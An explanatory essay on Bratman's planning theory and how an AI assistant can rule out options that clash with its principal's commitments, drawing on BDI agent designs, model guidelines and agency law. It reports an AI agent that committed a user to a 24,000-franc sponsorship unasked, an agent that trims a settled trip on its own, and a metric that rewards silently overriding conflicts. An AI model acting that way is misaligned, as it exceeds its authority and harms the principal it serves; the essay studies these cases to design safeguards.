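# How a principal's existing commitments limit the options an AI assistant may consider

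## How a person's existing plans rule options out

AI assistants now book travel, buy things and arrange meetings for people. The person an assistant acts for is its principal, who has usually made many commitments before the assistant starts work, such as a monthly budget, a promise to have dinner with a sister, or a decision to stop flying. A commitment is something the principal has settled on doing, keeping or refraining from, rather than something they would merely like. A train that arrives halfway through the dinner is a bad choice however cheap the ticket, but an assistant that doesn't know about the dinner may well book it.

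The main account of how commitments narrow a person's choices is the planning theory of intention, which the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman published in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Its central claim is that a person's existing plans rule out some options before the person starts weighing options. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman and two artificial intelligence researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack, turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, credits Bratman's account with fuelling a research programme on "belief-desire-intention" agents, which store what they have settled on separately from what they want.

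### Intentions as parts of partial plans

*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) starts with intentions about the future, such as Bratman's own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. This differs from a common view that reduces intention to desire and belief. On that view, when someone raises her arm to hail a cab, her intention is only the right connection between her desire for a cab, her belief that raising her arm will get her one, and the movement. Bratman gives two reasons for having intentions about the future instead of deciding everything as it comes up. Deliberation takes time and effort, and people can do only so much of it at the moment of action, so it helps to do some in advance. People also need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. Bratman's wife, for example, can arrange to meet his plane because he has settled on taking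 it.

Intentions of this sort belong to larger plans, and those plans are partial. Bratman and colleagues describe an agent who will lecture until noon, pick up a book on the way back, attend a meeting and then collect her child from school. Her plan has a gap in time because she has not decided what to do between the meeting and the school run. It also has gaps in means, because she has decided to buy the book but not which route to take to the shop or which credit card to use. The theory relies mainly on this second kind of gap, where a plan fixes an end and leaves the steps for later. The steps that eventually fill it are a subplan. Partial plans suit people because people cannot foresee much, and details worked out far ahead often turn out to be useless.

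One of Bratman's three demands on plans is consistency. Roughly, it should be possible to carry out all of a person's plans together if the person's beliefs are true. Desires don't have to be consistent in this way. Someone can reasonably want to spend Saturday in Boston and also want to spend it in Chicago, but planning to do both is a mistake.

Means-end coherence requires a person to fill in a partial plan over time, so that at each point its subplans are at least as extensive as they believe the plan then needs. A traveller flying on Sunday can leave open on Wednesday how she will reach the airport, but her plan is incoherent if she still has no idea an hour before the flight.

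Stability requires that plans resist reconsideration. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report", a judgement based on present information that has no hold on anyone once the information changes. Bratman thinks this comparison leaves out what happens after someone forms an intention. They arrange other things around it, so reopening it means checking every alternative against those arrangements and working out new means. He concludes that it is often reasonable to act on an earlier intention even when reconsidering it would have led one, also reasonably, to drop it. But a person who comes to believe that a plan is impossible has to reconsider it. Bratman still defended the same three demands in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), where he also asked why they should count as demands of rationality.

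### Relevance and admissibility

A plan that someone has already adopted affects their later thinking in two ways. It gives them a problem to solve, and so determines which options are relevant. It also rules out options that conflict with what they have settled, leaving only the admissible ones. Relevance follows from the demand for means-end coherence, and admissibility from the demand for consistency.

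Bratman's example shows how plans pose problems and rule out some of the solutions. He is at a hotel and intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. His plan is partial because he has not decided how to get to the airport, which is the problem he must solve. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so the limousine is inadmissible. A cab or a bus after the meeting would work, so both are relevant and admissible. He then does what people ordinarily think of as deciding, which is to weigh speed and convenience against cost and pick one.

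The plan that creates the problem is different from the plan that rules out the option. The limousine would suit Bratman's flight, but it conflicts with his plans with a friend, which have nothing to do with the airport. Someone who knew only about the flight would think the limousine a sensible suggestion. The exclusion also depends on what Bratman believes. If he learned that the limousine had a later departure, it would become an option again without any change to his plans.

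An option is inadmissible if a person cannot carry it out together with their existing commitments, given what they believe about the world. An admissible option can still be irrelevant. Cariani describes someone who has settled on cooking for a family of four over a weekend. Visiting a music shop may be compatible with the cooking, but it does not help her get the food bought, so she can ignore it while she works on that problem. The rest of the theory's application to assistants depends mostly on admissibility, which Bratman calls a "filter of admissibility" on options.

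### Why exclusion is different from a heavy weight

For Bratman, speed, comfort and price are ordinary reasons, which people weigh against each other. Plans provide what he calls framework reasons, which determine which options people weigh. The plan to meet the friend rules out the limousine before anyone compares it with the cab, rather than outweighing the limousine's advantages.

Suppose that on speed, comfort and price the limousine scores 9, the cab 7 and the bus 5. A planner that treats missing the friend as a penalty might take 4 points off the limousine, leaving it at 5, and choose the cab. If the limousine company then halves its fare and the limousine's score rises to 12, it still has 8 after the deduction, so the planner chooses it and misses the friend. A planner that filters out options that conflict with meeting the friend never scores the limousine, so the discount doesn't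 affect its choice.

An infinite penalty would produce the same choice as the filter whenever some compatible option exists. But the planner would still have to assess every option's merits and then discard some of the assessments, unless it skipped the options that clash, which is what the filter does. Finite penalties also work badly when no option is compatible. Suppose the cabs are on strike and the buses have stopped. A planner using penalties picks the limousine as the least bad option and carries on. A filter returns no options, so the traveller learns that his two plans conflict. He cannot rationally intend to catch the flight while believing that he has no way to reach it, so he has to knowingly reconsider one of the plans.

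For Bratman, framework reasons can justify ignoring an option that might be better because having stable plans, overall and over time, serves what a person rationally wants. This leaves him open to the objection that a particular exclusion may be a loss, and he accepts that some will be. Cariani adds the milder qualification that people do consider conflicting options when they plan for contingencies, such as a bike ride if the weekend is dry and a museum if it rains. Even then, settled plans limit which contingencies are worth thinking about.

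### The 1988 design

The architecture that Bratman, Israel and Pollack described, which later writers call IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture), puts the filter between the processes that suggest options and the process that weighs them. The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes, which describe what it knows how to do and what those actions achieve. Only the adopted plans constrain the agent, so it can know a recipe without being committed to using it.

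Options come from two components. The means-end reasoner proposes subplans to complete each partial plan. If the agent has decided to read a certain book today, it might propose getting the book from the bookshop or from the library. It can run at any time, and it must run when a plan is in danger of becoming incoherent because the agent has not settled how to carry it out. The opportunity analyzer responds to changes in the surroundings and proposes options the agent was not looking for, such as an unexpected chance to get something it wants or a way to avoid a new threat.

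Every proposal then goes to the compatibility filter, which checks it against the plans already adopted. If the library is an hour away and the agent has a meeting in half an hour, the filter rules out the library and keeps the bookshop. The remaining options pass to deliberation, which weighs them against one another if they compete. The design doesn't specify how deliberation weighs them; Cariani assumes an expected value calculation for the sake of his argument. Whatever deliberation selects becomes a new intention and joins the adopted plans, where it constrains the next round.

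A second component, the filter override, runs alongside the compatibility filter and lets the agent consider an incompatible option that meets preset conditions. The agent then weighs that option against the earlier intention and may still keep the intention.

The 1988 paper is a specification and contains no experiments. Bratman and colleagues end by listing the procedures a builder would still have to supply, including the compatibility check and the override. They insist that filtering must take much less computation than deliberating. Otherwise, there would be little point in having a separate filter.

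### Clashing with a plan and clashing with its details

Because plans are partial, an option can conflict with one way of completing a plan without conflicting with the plan itself. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, an agent is thinking of spending all her cash at lunch, and she also plans to buy a book. If her plan includes paying for the book in cash, the lunch is inconsistent with it. If she has only decided to buy the book, the lunch rules out just the subplan of paying in cash, and she can still use a credit card.

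The more detail a person has filled in, the more options their plan excludes. Suppose someone plans to buy a book and decides in the morning, for no particular reason, to pay cash. If that leaves too little cash for lunch, the decision has ruled lunch out, though both would have fitted had she left the payment method open. This is a further reason to keep plans partial until the details matter. It is also a reason to check which part of a plan causes a clash. When lunch conflicts only with paying cash, the simplest fix is to change the payment method. An agent that dropped lunch or the book instead would be treating a detail as if it were the commitment.

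### Why have a filter at all

Bratman and colleagues originally argued that existing plans should rule options out because deliberation takes time. They saw a gap in both of the traditions they drew on. In decision theory, an agent chose the option with the highest expected value from a given list, as if working that out took no time. The planning programs of the day allowed for the time planning takes, but generally assumed that the world would not change in the meantime. The longer a real agent deliberates, the more likely it is that something will change and undermine its assumptions. An agent that has planned to attend a meeting can avoid much of this deliberation. It thinks about how to get there, takes its attendance for granted when it plans other things, and spends no time on options that would make it miss the meeting.

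This reason weakens as computing power grows. Cariani accepts that an agent with effectively unlimited computing power for its task does not need separate filtering and deliberation, and he cites an earlier remark to the same effect by Pollack and Marc Ringuette. But he doubts that many interesting tasks are like that. He points out that planning includes choosing when to change the subject of a conversation and finishing a half-written script, and that brute computation does not settle either. People also need plans to coordinate with each other, and a faster computer does not remove that need. Bratman's wife has arranged to be at the airport, and she would still be relying on him to be on that plane however quickly he could recalculate the best use of his Sunday.

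### An objection from reinforcement learning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, objects to the order of events in Bratman's picture, in which a person first forms an intention, which ends deliberation about the goal, and then plans the means. In model-based reinforcement learning, an influential family of models in cognitive science, an agent learns what its actions tend to bring about and plans by simulating sequences of actions and adding up the expected rewards. Planning is then part of deciding, and the agent selects ends and means together. The best reply is that the filter needs only some things to stay settled when later options come up, however people came to settle them, and there is evidence that people do settle things. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had 50 students steer a figure on a grid to either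 of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. On the last trial, just after a student's moves had shown which restaurant they were heading for, the program pushed the figure back so that the other one was closer. Thirty-five of the 50 kept going to the original restaurant, and none of 50 runs of a reward-maximising model did. That is one engineered trial per person in a simple game, and Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), trace part of such persistence to the mental effort of switching, which a richer learning model could include. But they also describe work in which people chose a goal by habit and then planned flexibly towards it, which is close to Bratman's order of events. A second 2026 abstract, *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, gives the example of a burdensome chore due by Friday. People can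 decide to do it early in the week and then do it, although on each day putting it off looks better, and the abstract argues that models built only from choices about the next step cannot satisfactorily explain this.

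## What changes when an assistant applies the filter for someone else

When Bratman works out how to get from his hotel to the airport, he knows his own plans, checks whether taking the limousine fits them, and can cancel on his friend if he changes his mind. If he hands the job to an assistant, the assistant does the checking, but the plans and the right to change them remain his. This changes the filter in three ways.

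Bratman can notice that the limousine clashes with one of his appointments without consulting a list, but an assistant can rule out only options that clash with the commitments it has heard about or found. The definition of an inadmissible option also needs a small change, because it depends on beliefs about the world, and the assistant and its principal may believe different things. If the assistant has found a later limousine that Bratman doesn't know about, it should presumably rely on him for his commitments and on whoever has the better timetable for the limousine times.

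The assistant can also deliberate with far less effort. Someone booking a trip might compare five flights before losing patience, while software can compare several hundred.

The assistant also cannot change a plan on the principal's behalf. Bratman changes his plan if he decides to skip the friend, but the plan stays the same if the assistant only concludes that he ought to. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, describes this relationship as a mandate, a revocable authorisation that sets out what an agent may do for a principal. A standing mandate lets a personal assistant act for months without fresh instructions, but the authority still comes from the principal. Ferreira's paper is theoretical. It adds to Bratman's theory the point that having an intention does not settle when to act on it.

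### The objection from cheap deliberation

The 1988 design had a filter because deliberation takes time, so an assistant that can score five hundred itineraries in a moment seems not to need one. It could also score the itineraries that conflict with the dinner, count the missed dinner against them, and pick the best option overall. Sometimes a filter would exclude that option, such as a much cheaper train that conflicts with a dinner the sister would happily move to Sunday.

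*A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005), by researchers who designed office assistants, came close to this objection. It proposed a model for an assistant whose user may delegate tasks that conflict with each other or are impossible. The user can also give the assistant "advice", meaning guidance on how to carry out and manage the tasks. The assistant uses a single mechanism to adopt new goals and revise existing commitments.

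Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith describe a mechanism of this kind in detail in *A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent*. They separate candidate goals, which may conflict, from adopted goals, which may not. "Interview Alice at nine on Monday" and "interview Bob at nine on Monday" can both be candidates, but the agent can adopt only one. Advice can limit which goals the agent adopts ("attend only one conference this summer") or how it pursues them ("fly on a US carrier"). Adopted goals must be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs, and the agent must be able to achieve them together, given its current intentions and available plans. They must also be reasonable, a condition that covers requests that meet the others but still look like a mistake. If a user asks for a laptop, forgets, and asks again the next day, the agent could buy both, but it should check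 before buying the second.

Thangarajah and colleagues note that many formal models treat goal adoption as filtering, which keeps as many of the user's desires as are compatible. They think this is often wrong because it puts too much emphasis on current goals. In their main example, a user with $850 in general funds is buying a laptop and has arranged to attend the CP conference. She then asks to attend AAMAS, a conference in Europe, which she cannot afford. A simple filter would reject the request. Their agent instead searches over changes to the whole set of goals, such as dropping the laptop or CP, shortening the CP trip by skipping the workshops, or applying for a departmental travel grant. Because the user has told it never to drop an intention, it shortens the CP trip and applies for the grant, and it can adopt the AAMAS goal if the grant is approved.

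Those two changes should be judged separately. The grant adds money without altering any commitment, so a filter allows it, provided the assistant keeps looking for ways to make excluded options compatible. AAMAS is inadmissible on the present balance but would be admissible on a larger one. Shortening the CP trip, by contrast, alters something the user had settled. The agent does it despite a cancellation charge because its scoring in this example ignores the cost of changing plans. The user had forbidden dropping a plan but had not mentioned trimming one. The model does allow the agent to consult her, for instance about whether to give up the laptop, but only when it cannot find a clearly best change, so an agent confident in its scores would have no reason to ask. The model is also a proposal on paper, and it remains an open question whether an agent could solve the optimisation quickly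 enough in practice.

Unlimited computation would not give an assistant the numbers it needs to weigh options, either. In the earlier airport example, the cab won only because the planner took 4 points off the limousine for missing the friend. Bratman might have a rough sense of how much the friend matters, but an assistant has to guess, and if it guesses 1 point instead of 4, the limousine beats the cab by 8 to 7. To exclude the limousine, the assistant only needs to know that Bratman has settled on the meeting. Excluding it can be a mistake if the meeting was a loose suggestion that the friend would gladly move, because Bratman then loses the better ride. But his plans stay as he made them, and he can correct the mistake by telling the assistant that the meeting can move.

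### The reasons for filtering that remain

The objection defeats the original reason as it applies to the assistant's own computing, but three other reasons remain. They support different amounts of filtering.

One is that the principal's attention is still scarce. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, a position paper on personal agents that keep working for someone across tasks and over time, propose to score such agents by

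AOI = U − λP

where AOI stands for Agentic Oversight Index. U is the value the agent delivers minus its own running costs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. P is the burden of supervising it, relative to a person doing the whole job unaided, and λ sets how much each unit of that burden counts. Computing costs enter only through U, so the score keeps the cheap resource apart from the expensive one. Suppose two assistants end up booking the same train, worth U = 0.6, with λ = 0.5. One sends the principal ten itineraries, four of which run through the dinner, and the burden is 0.4. The other sends only the six that fit, and the burden is 0.2. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.5.

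This reason applies only to what the assistant shows the principal. An assistant could score all ten itineraries privately and show the best two, which would save as much attention as a filter does. The index also has the side effect of penalizing questions about real conflicts, because they add to P. An assistant that books over the dinner without mentioning it therefore scores higher than one that asks, unless whoever measures the delivered value notices the missed dinner.

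Other people also rely on the plans. The sister has kept the evening free and perhaps found a babysitter. An assistant that recalculated the best week every time a fare changed could move the dinner three times, with almost no effort on its part but considerable trouble for her. Wu and colleagues describe a company where engineers find a defect that blocks a release still listed on the launch calendar for today. An agent acting for the project manager could postpone the internal launch and notify the teams that were relying on the old date. It could not revise a promise to a customer, because that decision belongs to the sales team.

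Reliance is a good reason to keep appointments and promises stable. It is a weaker reason for private commitments, such as a monthly budget or a decision to stop flying, because often only the principal will later rely on them. Reliance also doesn't show that the assistant should exclude conflicting options rather than penalize them heavily, since a careful planner could include the sister's trouble when scoring each option.

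The best reason for an assistant not to reopen a settled question itself is that the decision belongs to the principal. Whether to break a promise to a sister is the principal's choice, even if the assistant can predict it very accurately. Wu and colleagues describe a work trip that conflicts with a parent–teacher meeting the user promised weeks earlier to attend. They suggest that the agent first look for a later departure instead of clearing the calendar and, if neither the trip nor the meeting can move, bring the conflict back to the user. Similarly, if a purchase the user ordered would push a portfolio past a limit the user had chosen, they say the agent should pause the order and ask.

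This reason would hold however well the assistant reasoned, because it does not depend on the assistant being slow or mistaken. But it only sets a default. A principal who says "move anything on Thursday except the school meeting" has given the assistant part of the authority, so the assistant may move a lunch that day without asking. The default limits only what the assistant does, and the assistant may still think about anything.

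Together, these reasons suggest a different use for the filter from the 1988 design, which applied it before deliberation to save computing. An assistant with computing to spare can exclude options that clash with the principal's commitments when it compares options to book or recommend. It can then run a second comparison that includes them, and use it only to judge whether to tell the principal about the conflict. Deciding when a clashing option is good enough to mention is a question about the filter override. If the assistant ran a single comparison with every option included, a clashing option could come out on top, and the principal's commitment would depend on the assistant declining its own first choice every time.

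### Ruling options out is less than pursuing the plans

The filter only requires the assistant to avoid interfering with the principal's plans. An assistant that books trains has to avoid the evening of the dinner, but that does not mean it should reserve the table, remind the principal to buy flowers, or suggest a better restaurant.

Bratman's demands of consistency and means-end coherence explain the difference. A person has to meet both for everything they have settled. An assistant that takes on one task has to fill in the steps for that task alone, and only has to act consistently with the rest of the principal's plans. It therefore has to know that the dinner exists and when it is, but not what would make it go well. This limited duty also doesn't permit the assistant to spend money or write to people about matters nobody asked it to handle.

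The smaller duty, not to obstruct the principal's plans, can still be demanding. An assistant that spends the last of a monthly budget on a first-class ticket obstructs every plan that needed the money, even though it never changed those plans.

Many designers want more than this from an assistant. Wu and colleagues include "proactive service", in which the agent acts on what it infers the user wants without being asked. Ferreira's central question is when an assistant should act unprompted, and when it should ask, wait or deliberately hold back. These are separate decisions about how much help to give, and a principal can want the filter without the other kinds of help. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, had already argued that adjusting an agent's autonomy requires an explicit theory of delegation, and also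 modelled help in levels.

The same limit applies to the principal's welfare. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes between following a person's instructions, doing what the person intends, and serving the person's interests. Filtering by commitments is a way of doing what the person intends. If someone has settled on a tiring visit to a difficult uncle, the visit rules out a clashing concert even if the concert would do them more good. The check on the forgotten laptop request goes further, since Thangarajah and colleagues meant it for requests that are not in the user's best interest. That check may be a good feature, but the planning theory does not justify it.

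### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values. The first, faithfulness to human intent, requires models to understand what users intend and value instead of simply following instructions literally, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model helping to compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

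Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example that matches the filter more closely. A user has told ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate fondant, the model should ask a simple question and place the order if they confirm the exception. If they ask for cupcakes for their child's class, it should place the order without asking. The instruction works as a commitment with a limited scope, so the user has to reopen the matter to order the fondant but not the cupcakes, which fall outside it. The same edition warns the model against treating its prediction of what a user wants as a decision the user has made, which agrees with the argument from authority.

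Authority limits, which bound what the assistant may do, look similar but work differently. For example, before booking a business trip to London, the model has to propose a scope with a $4,000 budget cap and a 24-hour deadline, then stay within it even where going outside it would serve the user. The user might be willing to spend $5,000 on the trip but not want software to do so unasked. An assistant can therefore respect every limit on its authority and still book a $900 flight that lands halfway through the dinner.

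OpenAI's Model Spec covers unintended consequences as side effects. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) listed controlling them among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in the details of an underspecified instruction while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. The new edition makes controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer thezvi regrets this as a demotion from the root level, which only OpenAI can set. The lower level seems right for side effects on the principal's own plans, since the principal is entitled to change them. The worry has more force when the effects fall on other people. thezvi also reports that, under the new edition, the model should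 check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says Claude should attend to a person's underlying goals and unstated standards, and read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a bug fix presumably wants the rest of the program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. This is close to the distinction between not obstructing a plan and pursuing it. Claude should also avoid high-stakes actions that its principals (Anthropic, its business customers and users) have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. To judge what they would prohibit, Claude has to infer commitments nobody has stated. The constitution and the Model Spec call for much the same behaviour on this point, although thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character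 with the Model Spec's rules.

Both documents describe aims. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition, as CNA reports.

### How the law reads an instruction to a human agent

Courts have long dealt with people who act for others on incomplete instructions, and the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) summarises the American rules. Under section 2.02, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and what is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context, including circumstances the agent knows or has reason to know.

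Suppose a principal tells a human assistant who knows about the dinner to "book me the cheapest train on Friday", and that train arrives halfway through the meal. The instruction literally includes that train, but a reasonable assistant would not think the principal meant it, so booking it without asking is probably outside the assistant's authority. The law reaches this result by interpreting the instruction, whereas Bratman's filter compares the option with the principal's other plans, and the two usually agree. Both allow the booking if the principal says "the cheapest train, even if I miss dinner", because the principal has then reopened the question of whether to be there. An assistant with no reason to know about the dinner also acts within its authority when it books the train, but it may be hard to argue that software with access to the principal's calendar and email had no reason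 to know.

The comparison is only an analogy, because the Restatement treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as an agent. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses Bratman's theory to ask who should pay when such a program does harm. In one case, which Yao takes from a *New York Times* report, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

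Yao argues that the man planned the end and the agent chose the means, and that nobody asked him about the sponsorship, so he never had the chance to make it part of his plan. A general request for access should not authorise a five-figure payment, so Yao would hold the developer or the company that deployed the agent responsible first, unless the user had knowingly given it blanket authority to make contracts. Yao proposes a confirmation step before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. This would probably have stopped the sponsorship, but it would do little for the dinner, because a cheap, refundable train ticket meets none of those conditions.

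## Which of a principal's attitudes count as commitments

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to book a train from London to Edinburgh on Friday. From her messages and past bookings, the assistant learns that she intends to speak at a conference there on Saturday morning, that she no longer flies, and that she has promised to meet her sister for dinner in Edinburgh at seven on Friday. She likes window seats, nearly always takes the 8.15, and would love to see the Northumberland coast one day. She has also told the assistant to ask her before spending more than £150.

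All seven facts bear on the trip, but an assistant that used every one to rule out options would soon have none left. Her intention, her policy on flying and her promise rule out options. Her preference, her habit and her wish only count in favour of some of the remaining options. The spending limit restricts only what the assistant may buy without asking. For example, a £180 train that arrives at five fits everything she has settled, so the assistant can recommend it but has to ask before buying it.

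### A procedure for sorting them

An assistant can sort most attitudes by asking four questions in order.

1. Whom does it bind? If it restricts only what the assistant may do, it is an authority limit, and the principal can go past it herself whenever she likes.
2. If it concerns the principal's own conduct, has she settled the matter? If she hasn't, it is a wish, a preference or a habit, and it usually only adds weight.
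3. If she has, did she settle what to do, or how much something should count? "I don't fly" settles what to do. "I care about emissions" settles how much something counts, so it favours the train without excluding the plane.
4. If she settled what to do, does it cover one occasion or a kind of occasion, and has she given anyone her word?

A one-off intention, a personal policy and a promise all exclude options, but they end differently. A principal can drop her intention to speak at a conference by changing her mind. If she decides to miss a dinner she promised her sister she would attend, her sister will still be expecting her, so the assistant might ask whether her sister knows.

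### How to tell whether something is settled

The main test of whether an attitude is a commitment is whether the principal considers the question settled. Strength of feeling is a poor guide, since people can badly want two things they know they can't have together.

An assistant can rarely observe which decisions a principal regards as settled, so it needs indirect evidence. One kind is whether she has taken further steps that depend on a decision, such as booking a hotel or asking for a day off. This evidence is weaker when the steps are easy to undo, since people sometimes book refundable rooms in two cities while they decide between them.

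Another test of whether an attitude counts as a commitment is whether anyone relies on it. Alonso (2020), in *Planning on a Prior Intention*, gives the example of someone who intends to spend the weekend in Chicago, and whose friend therefore plans to meet him for lunch on Sunday. The philosopher David Velleman asks why anyone should plan around a visit if the visitor himself has no view on whether he will make it, and concludes that an intention must include a belief that one will carry it out. Alonso replies that coordination requires reliance, which is a different attitude from belief. For the attitude to count as a commitment, the principal must also have invited or accepted the reliance. A barista may start making a regular customer's coffee when he sees her cross the road, but the customer has not committed herself to buying it.

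The remaining test of whether an attitude is a commitment is whether the principal would need a reason, or owe an apology, for going against it. Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* reports that people who forget a long-scheduled meeting, or arrange two activities for the same time, call it a mistake, blame themselves and apologise to whoever was affected. Someone who merely prefers window seats owes no apology for taking an aisle seat. Breaking a private commitment seldom calls for an apology, but it does call for a reason. Someone who has given up flying needs a reason to board a plane, while someone who just likes trains doesn't. The test can mislead, because people also apologise for accidents.

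The probability that a principal will do something is a poor test of whether she is committed to doing it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) describes planning to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that, once he is on his bicycle, he may well forget. He still plans to stop, and a principal who often misses her Tuesday gym session may likewise still plan to go. Intentions also combine differently from beliefs about what is likely. Bratman argues that if someone rationally intends each of two things, it should be possible for her to intend both together without irrationality. But two things can each be more likely than not while doing both is unlikely. If an assistant gives a principal a 60% chance of going to the gym and, independently, a 60% chance of ringing her mother, it should give only a 36% chance to her doing both.

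### Policies, values and habits

A personal policy is an intention that covers a kind of occasion. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, gives the example of someone who likes wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards, so she adopts a policy of one glass. In the middle of dinner she will briefly rank a second glass above stopping. Bratman argues that there is a presumption in favour of following such a policy, so departing from it needs justification. A present ranking usually provides that justification, since people form policies from their rankings. Temptation can be an exception, because she knows she would later regret drinking the second glass and be glad to have refused it.

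The same paper explains why certain standing attitudes only add weight to options, without ruling any out. For Bratman, to value something is, in the basic case, to have a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration when deciding what to do. A principal who values local shops has therefore settled that being local counts in a shop's favor, and would be annoyed by an assistant that ignored this. But she can still buy from a supermarket without breaking that policy.

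Policies also have built-in limits. In *Habitual agency*, Owens (2017) imagines a policy of running every lunchtime, with an "exclusion zone" that rules out the discomfort of a summer shower as a reason to skip the run, but not the danger of a tropical storm. The policy also depends on its reasons. If the runner adopted it to live five years longer and then learns that running is more likely to give him a seizure, it no longer makes sense to continue as a matter of policy. An assistant that knows a policy but not its purpose can apply it in ordinary cases but is likely to misapply it in unusual ones.

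A habit need not have a single purpose. Owens describes someone who walks on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to get away from work and on Wednesday to escape a family row, and by Friday has a habit of walking daily, though he never decided anything about the following week. The woman who always takes the 8.15 may likewise never have decided to keep taking it, so the assistant can use her habit as a default or a tie-breaker but should not remove the 9.00 from the list. Parts of a skilled routine are even weaker evidence of a commitment. A basketball player has to stop on his left foot to shoot a jump shot, but Bratman thinks he may intend only the shot.

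Some habits do bind, however. In another of Owens's examples, Sarah meets the author of a book she has just read, who asks about a chapter she disliked. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tells him tactfully that she had reservations, although she sees no benefit in doing so. She has not adopted a rule against lying, but she would feel ashamed if she lied, or at least regret it. An assistant drafting her thank-you letter should not invent praise for the chapter. It can identify her commitment with the test of needing a reason, but not by looking only for explicit decisions.

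### Goals a principal may pursue together

A principal can apply for full-time jobs in Leeds and Bristol, knowing she could take only one. If her application to Leeds counted as a commitment to work there, the assistant would have to exclude the Bristol application.

Bratman's video-games case shows that a person can try to do something without intending to do it. He imagines playing two games at once, one with each hand, and guiding a missile towards a target in each. Both games are difficult, and he doubts he will hit either target. He also knows that the machines are linked so that he can hit either target but not both, and that they will shut down if he is about to hit both at the same moment. Playing both is still reasonable because it improves his chance of a reward. Suppose he hits target 1 through skill. On what Bratman calls the Simple View, a person who does something intentionally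 must have intended to do it, so he intended to hit target 1. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he must have intended that too. But it would be irrational to intend two things he knows he can't do together, and he has done nothing irrational. Bratman concludes that he intended neither hit, though he may have intended to try for each.

The job applicant has similarly settled on trying for each job. That commitment rules out some things, such as a holiday on the day of the Leeds interview, but not the Bristol application. Once she accepts the Leeds job, she has settled where she will work, and that rules out the Bristol interview.

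Bratman considers several objections to the argument. One is that plans need to be consistent only when they concern the future. He replies that the player may have planned his games that morning, and that nobody holds beliefs about the present to a lower standard than beliefs about the future. Another is that inconsistent intentions are worth having here because they are the best route to the reward, but trying for both targets is enough to get that benefit. A critic might also say that the player intentionally hit one of the two targets, whichever it turned out to be. That would be true of someone who fired a single shot at two targets side by side, but in Bratman's case each target guides its own attempt, and the player stops because he sees that he has hit target 1.

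Other philosophers accept the case but reject the demand for consistency. In *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, Núñez (2020) describes arguments that trying to do something implies intending it, or that having a goal simply is intending it. On either view, the player rationally intends both hits. Núñez offers these critics a narrower demand that they could accept, without insisting that it is the right one. Under this demand, a person who intends one end should not also intend another if she believes that *intending* the second would itself prevent the first. The player meets this demand because aiming at a hard target doesn't guarantee hitting it. If target 1 were so easy that he was bound to hit it, intending to hit it would prevent him from hitting target 2.

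The dispute makes little difference to an assistant. Applying for the second job is allowed on either view. Most of what an assistant does for a principal is like aiming at the easy target, since an assistant that tries to book a train will nearly always succeed. So it can't justify booking a train that clashes with the dinner by saying that it is only trying for both.

### Side effects of what the principal has settled

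Bratman (1987) argues that effects people expect from their plans but do not aim at do not play the role of intentions. His best-known case, which The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces to earlier examples by Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett, compares two pilots. Terror Bomber plans to kill the children in a school to terrorise the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Each then considers a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the children. Terror Bomber has to rule it out because his plan depends on killing them. Strategic Bomber can order it because their deaths were never part of his plan.

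The same difference arises in ordinary life. Suppose two people will be away from home on Friday night, one at a hotel so that nobody walks on her newly varnished floor, and the other at a conference. If a cousin asks each of them to stay at their home that night, the first has to refuse but the second could agree, even though both calendars may read "away, house empty".

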